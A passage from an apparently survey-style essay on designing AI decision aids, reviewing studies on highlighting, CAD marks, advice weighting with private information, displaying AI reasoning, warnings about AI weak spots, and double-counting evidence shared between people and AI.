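*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that may explain why some marks work and others don't. In an *attention difference*, the AI has detected a feature the person overlooked, such as a clause in a contract. In a *comprehension difference*, both have detected the feature but interpret it differently. For example, a manager may treat a job applicant's career gap as a warning sign, while the AI has found that such gaps do not predict performance.

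In their theoretical model, pointing out an overlooked feature always changes the person's mind. If the disagreement is about what a feature means, people yield only if they think their own understanding is poor enough compared with the AI's. A highlight can resolve a disagreement caused by inattention, because the person can look and see what they missed. It does little for the manager who has already seen the career gap and needs evidence that such gaps don't matter. This could also be why the ILIV-SHAP marks in the house-price experiment seemed to do harm with the AI that used only features people could already read.

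Li and colleagues show that the result still holds if the person and the AI sometimes detect features that aren't there, as long as these false alarms are rare enough and they also miss some real features. If they have false alarms but never miss a real feature, the result reverses. Designers should therefore expect marks to lose their persuasive power if many turn out to be false alarms.

The model also supports showing what the AI found when the AI and the person agree. Suppose a doctor and an AI both call a scan normal, but the AI detected and discounted a spot in the area the doctor considers decisive. Marking the spot could correct the doctor's mistake, which would remain if the display showed only the verdict.

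### Helping now or teaching the user

So far the reader's understanding has stayed the same from case to case. Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, ask what an algorithm should show to someone who learns from experience. Their example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from up to three independent tests. The true risk depends on the test results in fixed proportions, but the doctor assumes somewhat different ones:

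| Test | True effect on the risk | Effect the doctor assumes | Squared error if hidden | Squared error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

If the algorithm hides a test, the expected error is the square of the test's true effect. If it shows the test, the error is the square of the difference between the true effect and the effect the doctor assumes. For a single patient, the algorithm should therefore show tests 2 and 3 and hide test 1, even though test 1 is the most informative. The total error is then 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 for showing all three.

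Now suppose the doctor learns the true effect of a test after using it once. If the algorithm shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. If it shows only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one, because the doctor never learns how to read test 1. From the third patient on, showing all three tests gives the lower total error. Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative features the more weight it gives future decisions and the faster the person learns.

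They also prove that the algorithm can do as well as possible by showing the same features every time. This does not conflict with the housing simulation result, because their algorithm chooses tests before anyone knows the results, whereas the one in the simulation has all the values before it chooses. Designers should weigh the chance of catching a rare value with case-specific marks against the regular practice users get with the same evidence from a fixed list.

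The theory assumes that people eventually learn the true effects, and Noti and colleagues did not test it on people. This learning requires feedback, which a demand planner gets regularly but a radiologist may never get. Without feedback, showing people a feature they misread could just lead them to repeat the error.

### Findings without a mark

The best-known harm from highlighting comes from computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on medical images. *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared readers who had the software's marks with others who read the same mammograms without them. The test set contained an unusually large share of cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. Readers with the software detected fewer cancers overall, and the difference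 was largest for the cancers it had missed. The two groups took part in separate studies, so differences between the readers could account for some of the gap.

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe found the same cost in a laboratory experiment, reported in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). Participants without medical training searched noisy images for a target while the researchers tracked their eyes. Marks improved performance overall, but when images had marks, people examined less of the image and missed unmarked targets more often than they missed similar targets in images without marks.

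Overall accuracy can rise even when highlighting makes people miss more of the unmarked findings, because the gain on marked findings may outweigh that loss. Designers can check for this by testing whether people detect fewer unmarked findings with the marks on than they do on similar cases with the marks off. The test needs to include enough cases that the software gets wrong, since these may be too rare in ordinary use to reveal a difference.

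One remedy is to let people search before the marks appear. The sepsis doctors asked for this so they could form their own impression first. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This is only suggestive, because it compares separate experiments. Drew and colleagues also tried marks that helped people identify an object instead of showing them where to look. These marks did not significantly increase misses of unmarked targets, but they had no benefit either.

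### Search that stops too early

Finding one abnormality makes people less likely to find a second. Radiologists call this *satisfaction of search*. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) reviews earlier work and notes that people have often looked directly at the second abnormality without reporting it. A narrow task can have a similar effect even when people haven't already found something. In one study the paper describes, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted.

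A highlight could make this worse by supplying the first finding, although none of these results comes from a test of highlights. To check, a designer can use cases with two findings and compare how often people report the second when only the first is marked and when neither is. Eye tracking alone would not be enough, because people can look at a finding and still not report it.

If an AI model chooses what to mark, it may leave out the second finding as well. Shin gave four language models invented radiology reports that each described a lung nodule and a more dangerous problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models almost always reported the more dangerous problem when asked for all significant findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported it in only 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

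Shin's remedy was a separate AI process with an open-ended instruction to look for anything omitted. In a test with 24 scenarios, it restored every missing finding. The study has a single author, other language models did the scoring, and newer models may behave differently. A second list of findings would give a radiologist another chance to notice something, but the experiment studied omissions by machines and does not show whether people who have already reached a conclusion would use the list.

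### Risk scores that change priorities

A prominent score can change what people care about as well as what they believe. Green and Chen (2021) showed this in an experiment with 2,140 members of the public, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. Some participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Both decisions involve more than risk, since detention harms the defendant and refusing a loan leaves a house in disrepair.

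Seeing an algorithm's risk assessment made participants in the loan task more cautious about any given level of risk, and this shift alone reduced the aid they granted by about 8%. In the release task, seeing the assessment made participants respond more strongly to increases in risk. These changes counteracted the benefit of more accurate predictions. The participants were not judges or officials, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be in a real court or agency.

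A designer can detect such a shift by asking for both a probability and a decision in every case. Suppose loan officers who work without a score refuse applicants when they put the chance of default above 30%, but refuse above 20% when they can see the score. Their estimates may have become more accurate, but by the threshold rule for follow-ups on an X-ray, they now treat a default as four times as harmful as a refusal, up from 2.3 times. Unless the organisation wants this change, it is a drawback of the display, and measures of predictive accuracy would not show it.

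Giving the competing goal equal prominence, for instance by showing what an applicant would lose if refused, is a plausible remedy, but there is much less evidence for it than for the problem. Sivaraman and colleagues tried a related idea in one prototype, which let doctors select a treatment and see the patient's predicted risk under it. Some compared these risks to choose a treatment. But the screen still showed only one outcome at a time, and one doctor who saw the risk of death said the more pressing question was usually how to get patients off blood-pressure drugs.

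## Helping people use what the AI does not know

A designer can highlight a feature only if it is in the system's data. Some of the most useful evidence is missing from that data, such as a sales manager's knowledge of next week's promotion or a doctor's impression of the patient in the room. This private information is often the main reason for having a person make the final decision. But people tend to use it badly, because they give the AI's prediction about the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks.

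### Averaging at a constant rate

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) describes a habit called *naïve advice-weighting*. Someone with this habit makes a prediction, looks at the algorithm's, and takes a weighted average of the two, using the same weights in every case.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. It is right about ordinary sales but has no data on promotions. The manager knows that the first product will be on promotion, which adds 40 units, and that nothing unusual is planned for the second.

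| | Product on promotion | Product not on promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's unaided forecast | 120 | 90 |
| Equal average of the two | 110 | 95 |
| Correct forecast | 140 | 100 |

The manager's 120 consists of 80 for ordinary sales, which is 20 too low, and 40 for the promotion, which is right. Averaging the 120 with the algorithm's 100 halves both the mistake about ordinary sales and the effect of the promotion. The manager should add the full 40 to the algorithm's 100, which gives 140. Averaging can't produce 140, because any average of 100 and 120 falls between them.

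The correct forecasts imply a weight on advice of −1 for the first product and 1 for the second. If an analyst restricted weights to between 0 and 1, a manager who forecast the first product perfectly would be recorded as ignoring the algorithm. Without that restriction, the two weights average 0, so a manager who forecast both products perfectly would also seem to have ignored it. An average weight on advice can be badly misleading when people have private information only in some cases.

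The cost of constant weighting depends on how often the private information matters. This table gives the average error in units for the same example:

| Method | Promotions on half of the products | Promotions on one product in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 20 | 4 |
| Manager alone | 15 | 11 |
| Equal average | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Algorithm plus 40 for each promotion | 0 | 0 |

Instead of averaging, the manager would do better to ignore the algorithm when promotions are common and to copy it when they are rare.

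Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for the habit in an online experiment. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This increased their prediction error by 20–61%. A display that simply encouraged people to trust the algorithm more, or less, would have reduced one mistake and worsened the other.

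Designers can split past cases by whether the person had relevant information that the AI lacked, then estimate how much weight people gave the AI's advice in each group. If the two weights are about the same, people aren't adjusting for what they know. The split needs to be based on records made before the outcome, such as a promotions calendar, because people may wrongly remember having known things they learned later.

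### Which features the algorithm uses

Constant weighting can be a reasonable compromise for someone who does not know what the algorithm has taken into account. If the algorithm's estimate of 100 units already includes the promotion, the manager should keep it, and if not, the manager should raise it to 140. A manager who considers these equally likely would minimise the expected squared error by estimating 120, and would be wrong by 20 units either way.

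*Feature transparency* means telling people which variables the algorithm uses. In a second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, this reduced prediction error by 25%, because participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm. It worked even though participants could not see how the algorithm turned the variables into a prediction.

A display should name the important variables the algorithm lacks as well as those it uses. For a sales forecast, it might list past sales, price and season as included, and planned promotions and competitors' closures as not included. No screen could list everything an algorithm lacks, so designers should choose information that users have and that would change their decisions. Designers can estimate its effect on decisions by calculating its complementary information value from past cases.

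A variable can be missing from the algorithm's data and still affect its forecasts. If a shop runs the same promotion every December, the seasonal pattern will already include part of the promotion's effect, and a manager who adds the full effect of 40 units will count that part twice. The designer can check for this by comparing past forecasts with sales in promotion weeks. If the forecasts were only 10 units too low on average, the display should show that the algorithm leaves out promotions and that they usually require an extra 10 units.

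Explaining how an algorithm works is a different intervention, and it can make people less likely to follow good advice. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 450 students in an operations management class, in which about 95% said they would want to know how an algorithm worked. Students in the class then chose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit, with advice from an algorithm that ranked the parts by value per unit of weight and took them in that order until it reached the limit. Those who received an explanation of this procedure followed the advice less often than those who did not, even though the advice was optimal in this experiment.

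Haubitz and colleagues followed up with a preregistered experiment in which participants forecast demand for ten products, saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. Everyone received the same numbers, but the researchers varied the description of the algorithm. Explaining a simple algorithm reduced the weight people gave its advice, while explaining a complex one increased it. People who thought an algorithm too simple for the task used its advice much less, but thinking it too complex had no significant effect.

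The participants in these experiments had no private information that would have justified ignoring the advice. The algorithm's simplicity was also a poor reason to distrust it, because demand for each product varied around a constant average, and an average of past sales is hard to improve on as a forecast for such data. A designer who wants people to use their private information can list the algorithm's inputs without describing its formula. A very short list might also make the algorithm look too simple, which is worth checking in a pilot.

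### When the display shows the AI's reasoning

Many chatbots now show users a version of the reasoning behind an answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, found that showing this reasoning made people use their own information slightly less, even though it might help them notice what the AI has failed to consider.

The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and each judged 40 job candidates. For the first 20, both the participant and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw ratings from 1 to 5 of the candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, described as something a manager would learn by meeting the candidate. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so before the second set. Participants and the AI could use the same ten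 past hiring decisions to work out what mattered.

A formula determined the correct answers, and personality fit affected them most. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds that "hire" was correct by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education. If a candidate with a fit rating of 3 had odds of 1 to 4, an otherwise identical candidate with a rating of 5 would have odds of about 5 to 1. The researchers chose the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the fit rating and less accurate than people who had it.

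Participants made a decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, another saw one argument for the recommendation, and a third saw three.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, without the fit rating | Agreement with the AI, with the fit rating | Gain in accuracy from having the fit rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
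| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Every group relied on the AI less and became more accurate once they had information it lacked. But those who saw reasoning still agreed with the AI more often, and their accuracy rose by significantly less. The length of the reasoning made little difference to how often people agreed.

"Crowds out" is a strong term for an effect of this size. People who saw the extensive reasoning still got 82% of the gain of the group without reasoning, and the difference of 3.2 points is less than one decision in 20. Part of the difference may also be unrelated to the fit rating. The gain is accuracy on the second 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20, and reasoning modestly improved accuracy on the first 20, where the AI was the better judge. A higher starting point makes the gain smaller even if people use the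 new information equally well.

The participants also did not see the AI's raw reasoning, which often contains doubts and changes of direction. For the extensive version, the researchers had a language model write three reasons supporting the final decision, and for the brief version, it cut the reasoning to a single line of argument with a clear verdict. The experiment is therefore better evidence about tidy, one-sided arguments than about reasoning that reveals uncertainty. Tidy, one-sided arguments are common in real products, though. The result also agrees with the tutoring experiment described earlier, in which written reasons made people follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

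The two sets of experiments are compatible. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared people who knew which variables the algorithm used with people who did not, and found that the knowledge helped. Chen, Gao and Liang measured how reasoning affects people who already have that knowledge, since all the participants in their hiring experiment knew that the AI lacked the fit rating. The effect persisted even when participants decided before they saw the AI's recommendation. Designers should therefore tell users what the AI has not considered, but not assume that this will protect them from a persuasive argument on the same screen.

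When people have valuable information that the AI lacks, the safest default is to show the prediction and the missing variables, and to leave out the AI's arguments for its answer. An organisation that needs the arguments for audits can keep them on a separate page. The designer could also repeat the missing variable beside each recommendation, for instance "Recommendation does not consider personality fit. This candidate's rating: 5". Participants in the hiring experiment were told about the missing variable only once, before 20 decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reminder in every case would work better. If there is room for text, the earlier experiment on toxic conversations suggests that findings the recommendation missed are more useful than reasons in its favour.

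### Asking people what the AI could not observe

A list of missing variables covers only what the designer thought of. A display can also ask users, before they decide, whether they know anything relevant that the AI could not observe. This seems likely to help, because many of Enke's participants seemed never to think of the draws they could not see. Holstein and colleagues tested prompts about unobserved information in a 2023 online experiment. The prompts changed how people combined this information with the model's output but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, and the effects varied with people's experience of the subject.

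A prompt can fail by encouraging adjustments where none are needed. Take the earlier example with promotions on one product in ten, where copying the algorithm gives an average error of 4 units. Suppose a prompt leads the manager to get every promotion right, but also to change each of the other forecasts by 5 units for some minor reason. The average error rises to 4.5, so the manager would have done better without the prompt. "Nothing to add" should therefore be an easy answer to give, and probably the default.

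**Asking only for the adjustment.** Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, proposed asking people how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for information the algorithm does not use, rather than asking for their own forecast. They call the answer a *private information adjustment*, and the system uses it as an input to compute the final forecast. They proved, in simplified models of forecasting, that if people make random errors, this question leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a direct forecast.

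A variation on the sales example shows why. Suppose half of the products are on promotion, and only the manager knows about the 40 units that a promotion adds to demand. This part of demand has a standard deviation of 20 units across products. The algorithm forecasts ordinary sales correctly. The manager's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 units for ordinary sales and 5 units for the effect of a promotion.

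If the manager gives a direct forecast, its gap from the algorithm's forecast mixes private information with both kinds of error. A statistician who knows only the size of the gap can find the best fixed rule from the variances:

*share of the gap to count = variance of the private information / variance of the gap = 20² / (20² + 20² + 5²) = 0.48*

The statistician counts 48% of any difference between this gap and the average gap, because the rest is probably error. The resulting forecasts have a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 14 units. If the manager gives only an adjustment for the promotion, the manager's errors about ordinary sales don't affect the calculation. The share the statistician counts rises to 20² / (20² + 5²), or 94%, and the typical error falls to about 5 units. If the manager made no random errors about ordinary sales, the two questions would give the same result.

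Managers know the reasons for their own forecasts, so they can separate the promotion from the guess about ordinary sales and give each its proper weight. Constant weighting can still seem sensible because, as the 48% also shows, averaging is close to the best anyone can do with a forecast whose reasons they don't know.

The same idea works in a display where the person makes the final decision. In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to get participants to stop averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's, and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%. It fell by 25% in the feature transparency experiment, but because the two experiments were separate, the difference is only a rough guide to how much the additional guidance helped.

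When the AI gives a probability, the adjustment should multiply the odds, following the rule for independent signals. For example, a clinical history that is evidence of 3 to 1 in favour of a diagnosis would raise the AI's estimate from 10% to 25%. Doctors may find it hard to express a patient's history as a ratio, so a designer would need to test whether they can do so reliably.

### Dividing the work between forecaster and algorithm

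Separating what the algorithm does well from what the person knows is an old idea in business forecasting. In their review of this research, Haubitz and colleagues note that most companies let planners adjust statistical forecasts by hand. The algorithm applies rules consistently but may not adapt to an unusual situation. Planners can add information about the situation, but they are inconsistent and may have biases or incentives to forecast too high or too low. Whether their adjustments improve accuracy depends on the planner, the quality of the algorithm and the information available. Earlier work by Goodwin and Fildes found that people often made too little use of good statistical forecasts.

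These mixed results are a reason to require planners to give a reason for each adjustment. A form could show the algorithm's forecast, an adjustment preset to zero, and a short list of reasons such as a promotion, a strike or a new customer. A planner who feels that the forecast is low, but cannot name any information the algorithm lacks, would then have to notice that the adjustment rests on sales history the algorithm has already analysed. The form should take only a few seconds to complete, because the experiment on emissions figures showed that extra work can lead people to accept wrong AI outputs.

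The form also records each adjustment and the reason for it, so after a few months the designer can compare the adjustments for each reason with actual sales. If planners have added an average of 40 units for promotions when the forecast was only 25 units too low, the display can show them both figures the next time they enter a promotion. This would reveal a mistake in the size of the adjustment, which feature transparency alone cannot correct.

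One disadvantage is that the system no longer records what people would have forecast without the algorithm. The designer needs those unaided forecasts to estimate how much weight people give each signal, so it makes sense to collect them for a sample of cases before introducing the form.

### Telling people where the AI is weak

People can also use their own knowledge more selectively if they know when the AI tends to be wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people, who used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 80% of people in general, and the researchers chose the study's 40 cases so that it was right in 32.

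To find the AI's weak points, they trained a decision tree to predict whether the AI's answer would be right or wrong. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of simple questions. Some participants saw how often the AI was right about people in the same group, displayed as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals", next to its overall accuracy. Others saw less, or saw the AI's own confidence in each answer:

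| Information shown | Share of correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer, after being told that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did better than someone who copied the AI every time. Both also did significantly better than the group without AI, but the researchers recruited that group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Showing the AI's accuracy for similar people raised the score by 2.5 points compared with showing only its answer, but this is about one and a half times the standard error, so it could be due to chance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy made almost no difference, as in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues.

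Behzad and colleagues suggest that people judge when to trust an AI slightly better if they see a description of its weaknesses than if they see a confidence score. The evidence is weak, because the differences in how often the two groups followed wrong answers were not statistically significant, and the group with confidence scores made more correct decisions overall. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, in data where guessing would give 50%. A designer who already has a good confidence score may gain little by building such a tool.

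The experiment also shows that a misleading figure can do harm. The researchers chose the cases so that the figure was above 80% for half of the AI's mistakes and below 80% for the other half. When the AI was wrong, people who saw either kind of figure followed it less often than people who saw only the answer if the figure was low, but more often if it was high. Before displaying the AI's weak points, a designer should check on new cases how often the AI's errors fall outside them.

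Participants in this experiment had the same information as the AI, so a low figure could prompt them to be careful but gave them nothing new to add. Warnings are likely to be more useful when the person knows something the AI does not, or can reason about a case unlike any it learned from. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested messages for the second situation, where some cases are outliers relative to the AI's training data. Warnings and endorsements together reduced the distance between participants' predictions and the best possible prediction by 49%. This figure is not comparable with the 25% and 34% reductions in the demand experiments, which measured prediction error. In a further experiment, the messages also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

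A designer with records of past errors can combine a warning with feature transparency. If most of a forecasting system's large errors occurred in promotion weeks, the screen could display a warning in each new promotion week that the forecast leaves out promotions and has been 35 units too low on average during past ones. In other weeks, it could show that no known gap in the data affects the forecast. The manager would then know when and why to depart from the algorithm, and by roughly how much.

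## Keeping shared evidence from being counted twice

A promotion that is missing from the algorithm's data is new evidence, so the manager is right to add it in full. But the person and the AI often use the same evidence. In those cases, encouraging people to give the AI more weight can make their judgement worse, even if the AI is more accurate than they are.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A reader studies a scan and puts the probability at 40%. An AI system that has analysed the same scan, plus earlier scans the reader has not seen, puts it at 30%. If the AI is well calibrated and makes full use of everything the reader saw, the reader should lower their estimate to 30%, because the AI's figure already takes the reader's evidence into account. The earlier scans must have counted against the condition.

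A reader who treats the AI's output as independent goes up instead:

| | Probability | Odds | Evidence compared with the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 1 to 9 | – |
| Reader | 40% | 2 to 3 | 6 to 1 in favour |
| AI | 30% | 3 to 7 | 27 to 7 in favour |

The rule for independent signals gives odds of 1/9 × 6 × 27/7 = 18/7, or a probability of 72%. But most of the second signal comes from the scan the reader has already taken into account. The two signals look like separate reasons to suspect the condition because each alone puts the probability well above the base rate.

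Giving the AI more weight makes this worse. A reader who ignores the AI stays at 40%. With the weight of 0.26 estimated for the radiologists, the reader ends at 49%, with half weight at 57%, and with full weight at 72%. Averaging the two percentages gives 35%, which is much closer to the truth, but averaging was badly wrong in the earlier example of two independent readings of 50%. A reader who doesn't know how much the evidence overlaps therefore can't safely rely on any fixed way of combining two percentages.

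### An experiment on double-counting

The radiologists seem to have neglected this kind of overlap, but disputed diagnoses complicate their case. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) studied the error in a setting where the correct answer is easy to calculate. Students in Bonn estimated an unknown number and earned more the closer they came. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D.

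The two groups had the same information. In one task, the first group saw the four estimates, 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw A's estimate of 12 and its average with each of the other three, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could work out the original estimates, since if A is 12 and the average of A and B is 10.5, B must be 9. But anyone who averages the second group's numbers gets 9.88, because A's high estimate is part of all four. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

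Answers differed significantly between the groups in nine of the ten tasks. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is complete neglect of the overlap, the median participant scored 0.68 with the averages and 0.05 with the independent estimates, as Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix. Most people who saw the averages either corrected for the overlap or ignored it almost entirely. The error cost participants about €2.70, nearly half of what they typically earned for accuracy. Tripling the payments made people take longer but did not reduce the error.

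These participants had read how the averages worked and had calculated some themselves before they could begin. Why did so many still count A several times? Three variations suggest that they could do the arithmetic but did not notice that they needed to:

- With only two computers and one average, the neglect disappeared. The average was then the correct answer, so participants could simply copy it.
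- With two computers but three overlapping messages, the neglect came back, rising by 0.34 on the scale. The calculation was no harder, because one of the messages was still the correct answer.
- When participants switched between independent and overlapping estimates, and learned before each task which kind they would see, neglect fell by 0.25, from an average of 0.54 to 0.29. People who saw only independent estimates averaged 0.24, so little of the error was left.

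A hint to think carefully about what the averages implied worked about as well as switching. Experience may help less. In related trading experiments, participants learned the true number after every round and still improved little, if at all. One reason is that double-counting sometimes produces a better estimate by luck. In the task above, the true number was 10, so people who neglected the overlap came closer than those who reasoned correctly.

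The participants knew exactly how the computers had produced each message, but a doctor rarely knows which parts of a scan an AI relied on. A reminder about overlap can't help much unless the display also shows which parts those were.

### When an informative AI makes decisions worse

Amin and colleagues work out when the loss from double-counting exceeds the marginal value of the AI's signal. In their model, a person estimates a quantity from many equally informative pieces of evidence, and the AI reports a single estimate that averages its own pieces. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

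In the hospital planner example, we assume that what everyone knows about a normal week is worth ten pieces of evidence, and that the planner has ten more. The table shows the expected squared error that the model's formulas give for three AI systems, with the planner's error without the AI set at 100.

| AI's evidence | AI alone | Planner who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence | Planner who allows for the overlap |
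|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pieces, 4 of them shared | 133 | 106 | 99 |
| 10 pieces, 6 of them shared | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| 15 pieces, 9 of them shared | 80 | 87 | 79 |

A planner who allows for the evidence they share with the system makes better decisions with any of the three systems. If the planner ignores this overlap, using the first system makes their decisions worse, while using the second still produces better decisions than the planner or the system could make alone. With the third, the planner should leave the decision to the system.

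Two conditions have to hold for the AI to do harm. The overlap must be more than half, and the AI must be weak:

*AI's evidence < (2 × overlap − 1) × (prior evidence + person's evidence)*

For the first system the overlap is 0.8, so the limit is 0.6 × 20, or 12 pieces, and the AI has only five. If less than half of the AI's evidence is shared, even a weak AI helps someone who completely neglects the overlap. In this example, if the overlap is above 75%, a planner who neglects it can never do better by combining their judgement with the AI's than the better of the two would do alone, however strong the AI is.

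A more capable model's evidence doesn't necessarily overlap less with the human's evidence. Amin and colleagues show that a model that extracts more from the same pool of material picks up shared and new evidence in roughly constant proportions. This assumes that the model samples the pool at random, which real systems only approximate. Giving the AI a new source of data, such as earlier scans, changes the proportions more reliably than training a larger model on the same images.

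Kong and colleagues extend the analysis to yes-or-no decisions by people who also give the AI too little weight. They find that harm becomes possible once the overlap exceeds 1 − *weight*/2. This threshold is 50% for someone who gives the AI full weight, 75% at half weight and 87% at the radiologists' weight of 0.26. Underweighting therefore partly protects against double-counting, and a display that corrects only the underweighting can make a helpful AI harmful.

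In this model, however, double-counting does little harm to average accuracy. For example, a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone might use an AI that has 70% as much evidence, nine tenths of it shared with the person. Their accuracy would be 76.1% if they gave the AI half weight and 75.8% if they gave it full weight. Even with the worst possible AI, which adds nothing new, giving it full weight would lower their accuracy only to 74.8%. These figures assume that both answers are equally likely and equally bad to get wrong. Double-counting can distort probabilities much more, as in the reader's move to 72%, because it often makes people more confident without changing their answer.

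In some tasks, people and the AI share little evidence, so there is little to count twice. Kong and colleagues analysed data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a chatbot. They estimated that people already had about 7% of the evidence behind GPT-4o's answers and 13% of the evidence behind those of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with the chatbots, although people gave them only about a quarter of the proper weight.

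People would have done better by giving more weight to GPT-4o, the stronger chatbot. When they disagreed with it, they adopted its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that adopted it 92% of the time raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, probably because people could read Llama's answers and spot bad ones, but the rule could not.

The estimate of a quarter needs some caution. The researchers measured the strength of a chatbot's evidence by how often it answered the question correctly over up to 50 attempts. Participants never saw this figure, so some of the apparent underweighting may be reasonable doubt about an answer whose reliability they didn't know. It is also very uncertain how much people allowed for the overlap, though the data ruled out that they ignored it completely.

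### Gains without knowing how good the AI is

Another problem for people who want to allow for overlap is that they often don't know how accurate the AI is on their task. Byun and Wilder studied someone who knows their own accuracy and can see how the AI's predictions relate to their own, but has few true outcomes to check the AI against. This is common with a new model, because people can get predictions from it quickly but have to wait for the outcomes.

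Their solution is to respond only to the part of the AI's prediction that the person could not have anticipated. Suppose that when a planner expects 20 more admissions than normal, the AI usually forecasts 15 more. If it forecasts 25 more today, the surprise is +10, and the planner should raise the estimate by some fraction of that. If it forecasts 10 more, the surprise is −5, and the planner should lower the estimate, even though the AI also forecasts a busy week. The reader at 40% should lower their estimate for the same reason.

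The fraction has to be small enough to be safe whatever the AI's true accuracy. Byun and Wilder prove that a safe fraction above zero exists if the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth. Negative correlation means that when the person guesses too high, the AI tends to guess too low. If the errors are positively correlated, there is still a guaranteed gain under a stricter condition:

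*largest possible shared error < smallest possible link between AI and truth × share of the person's signal that is noise*

The first two quantities are covariances. If the link is at least 0.4 and a quarter of the variance in the person's signal is noise, the shared error must be below 0.1 for the AI to be certain to help. For a better judge, whose signal is only a tenth noise, the limit falls to 0.04. Experts therefore have the most trouble finding such an AI.

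Current models mostly fail the easier condition. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation between human errors and those of language models was 0.963. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.216. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so newer systems may differ. The first figure also probably overstates how much evidence people and models share, because when a hard-to-predict event happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, whatever evidence they used. The human forecasts on ForecastBench were also unusually poor, with an average squared error of 0.514, whereas answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give 0.25.

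Instructing the models to be different helped only occasionally. A prompt for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.498, but asking the model to correct likely human errors raised it to 0.995. The correlation was negative (−0.338) only when the prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments. Combining those predictions with the human forecasts reduced the squared error by 6%, compared with 3% for the ordinary prompt, even though the contrarian predictions were less accurate by themselves. A formula combined the predictions, so the result doesn't show that people would achieve this gain.

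### Displays for overlapping evidence

These results suggest four displays for tasks where the person and the AI share much of their evidence. The table shows each display as the reader at 40% would see it, along with the closest test on people.

| Display | What the reader would see | Closest test on people |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI adds | "Earlier scans: no change in two years. Lowers the odds by about a third." | Findings chosen to complement a recommendation improved judgements of toxic conversations |
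| The shared sources | "Based on the scan you have just read and two earlier scans." | Drawing attention to the independent estimates reduced neglect in the Bonn experiment |
| A combined estimate | "30%, including your own reading." | Neglect disappeared in Bonn when one message already combined both estimates |
| No prediction | The scan alone | None of the rule itself, which follows from theory |

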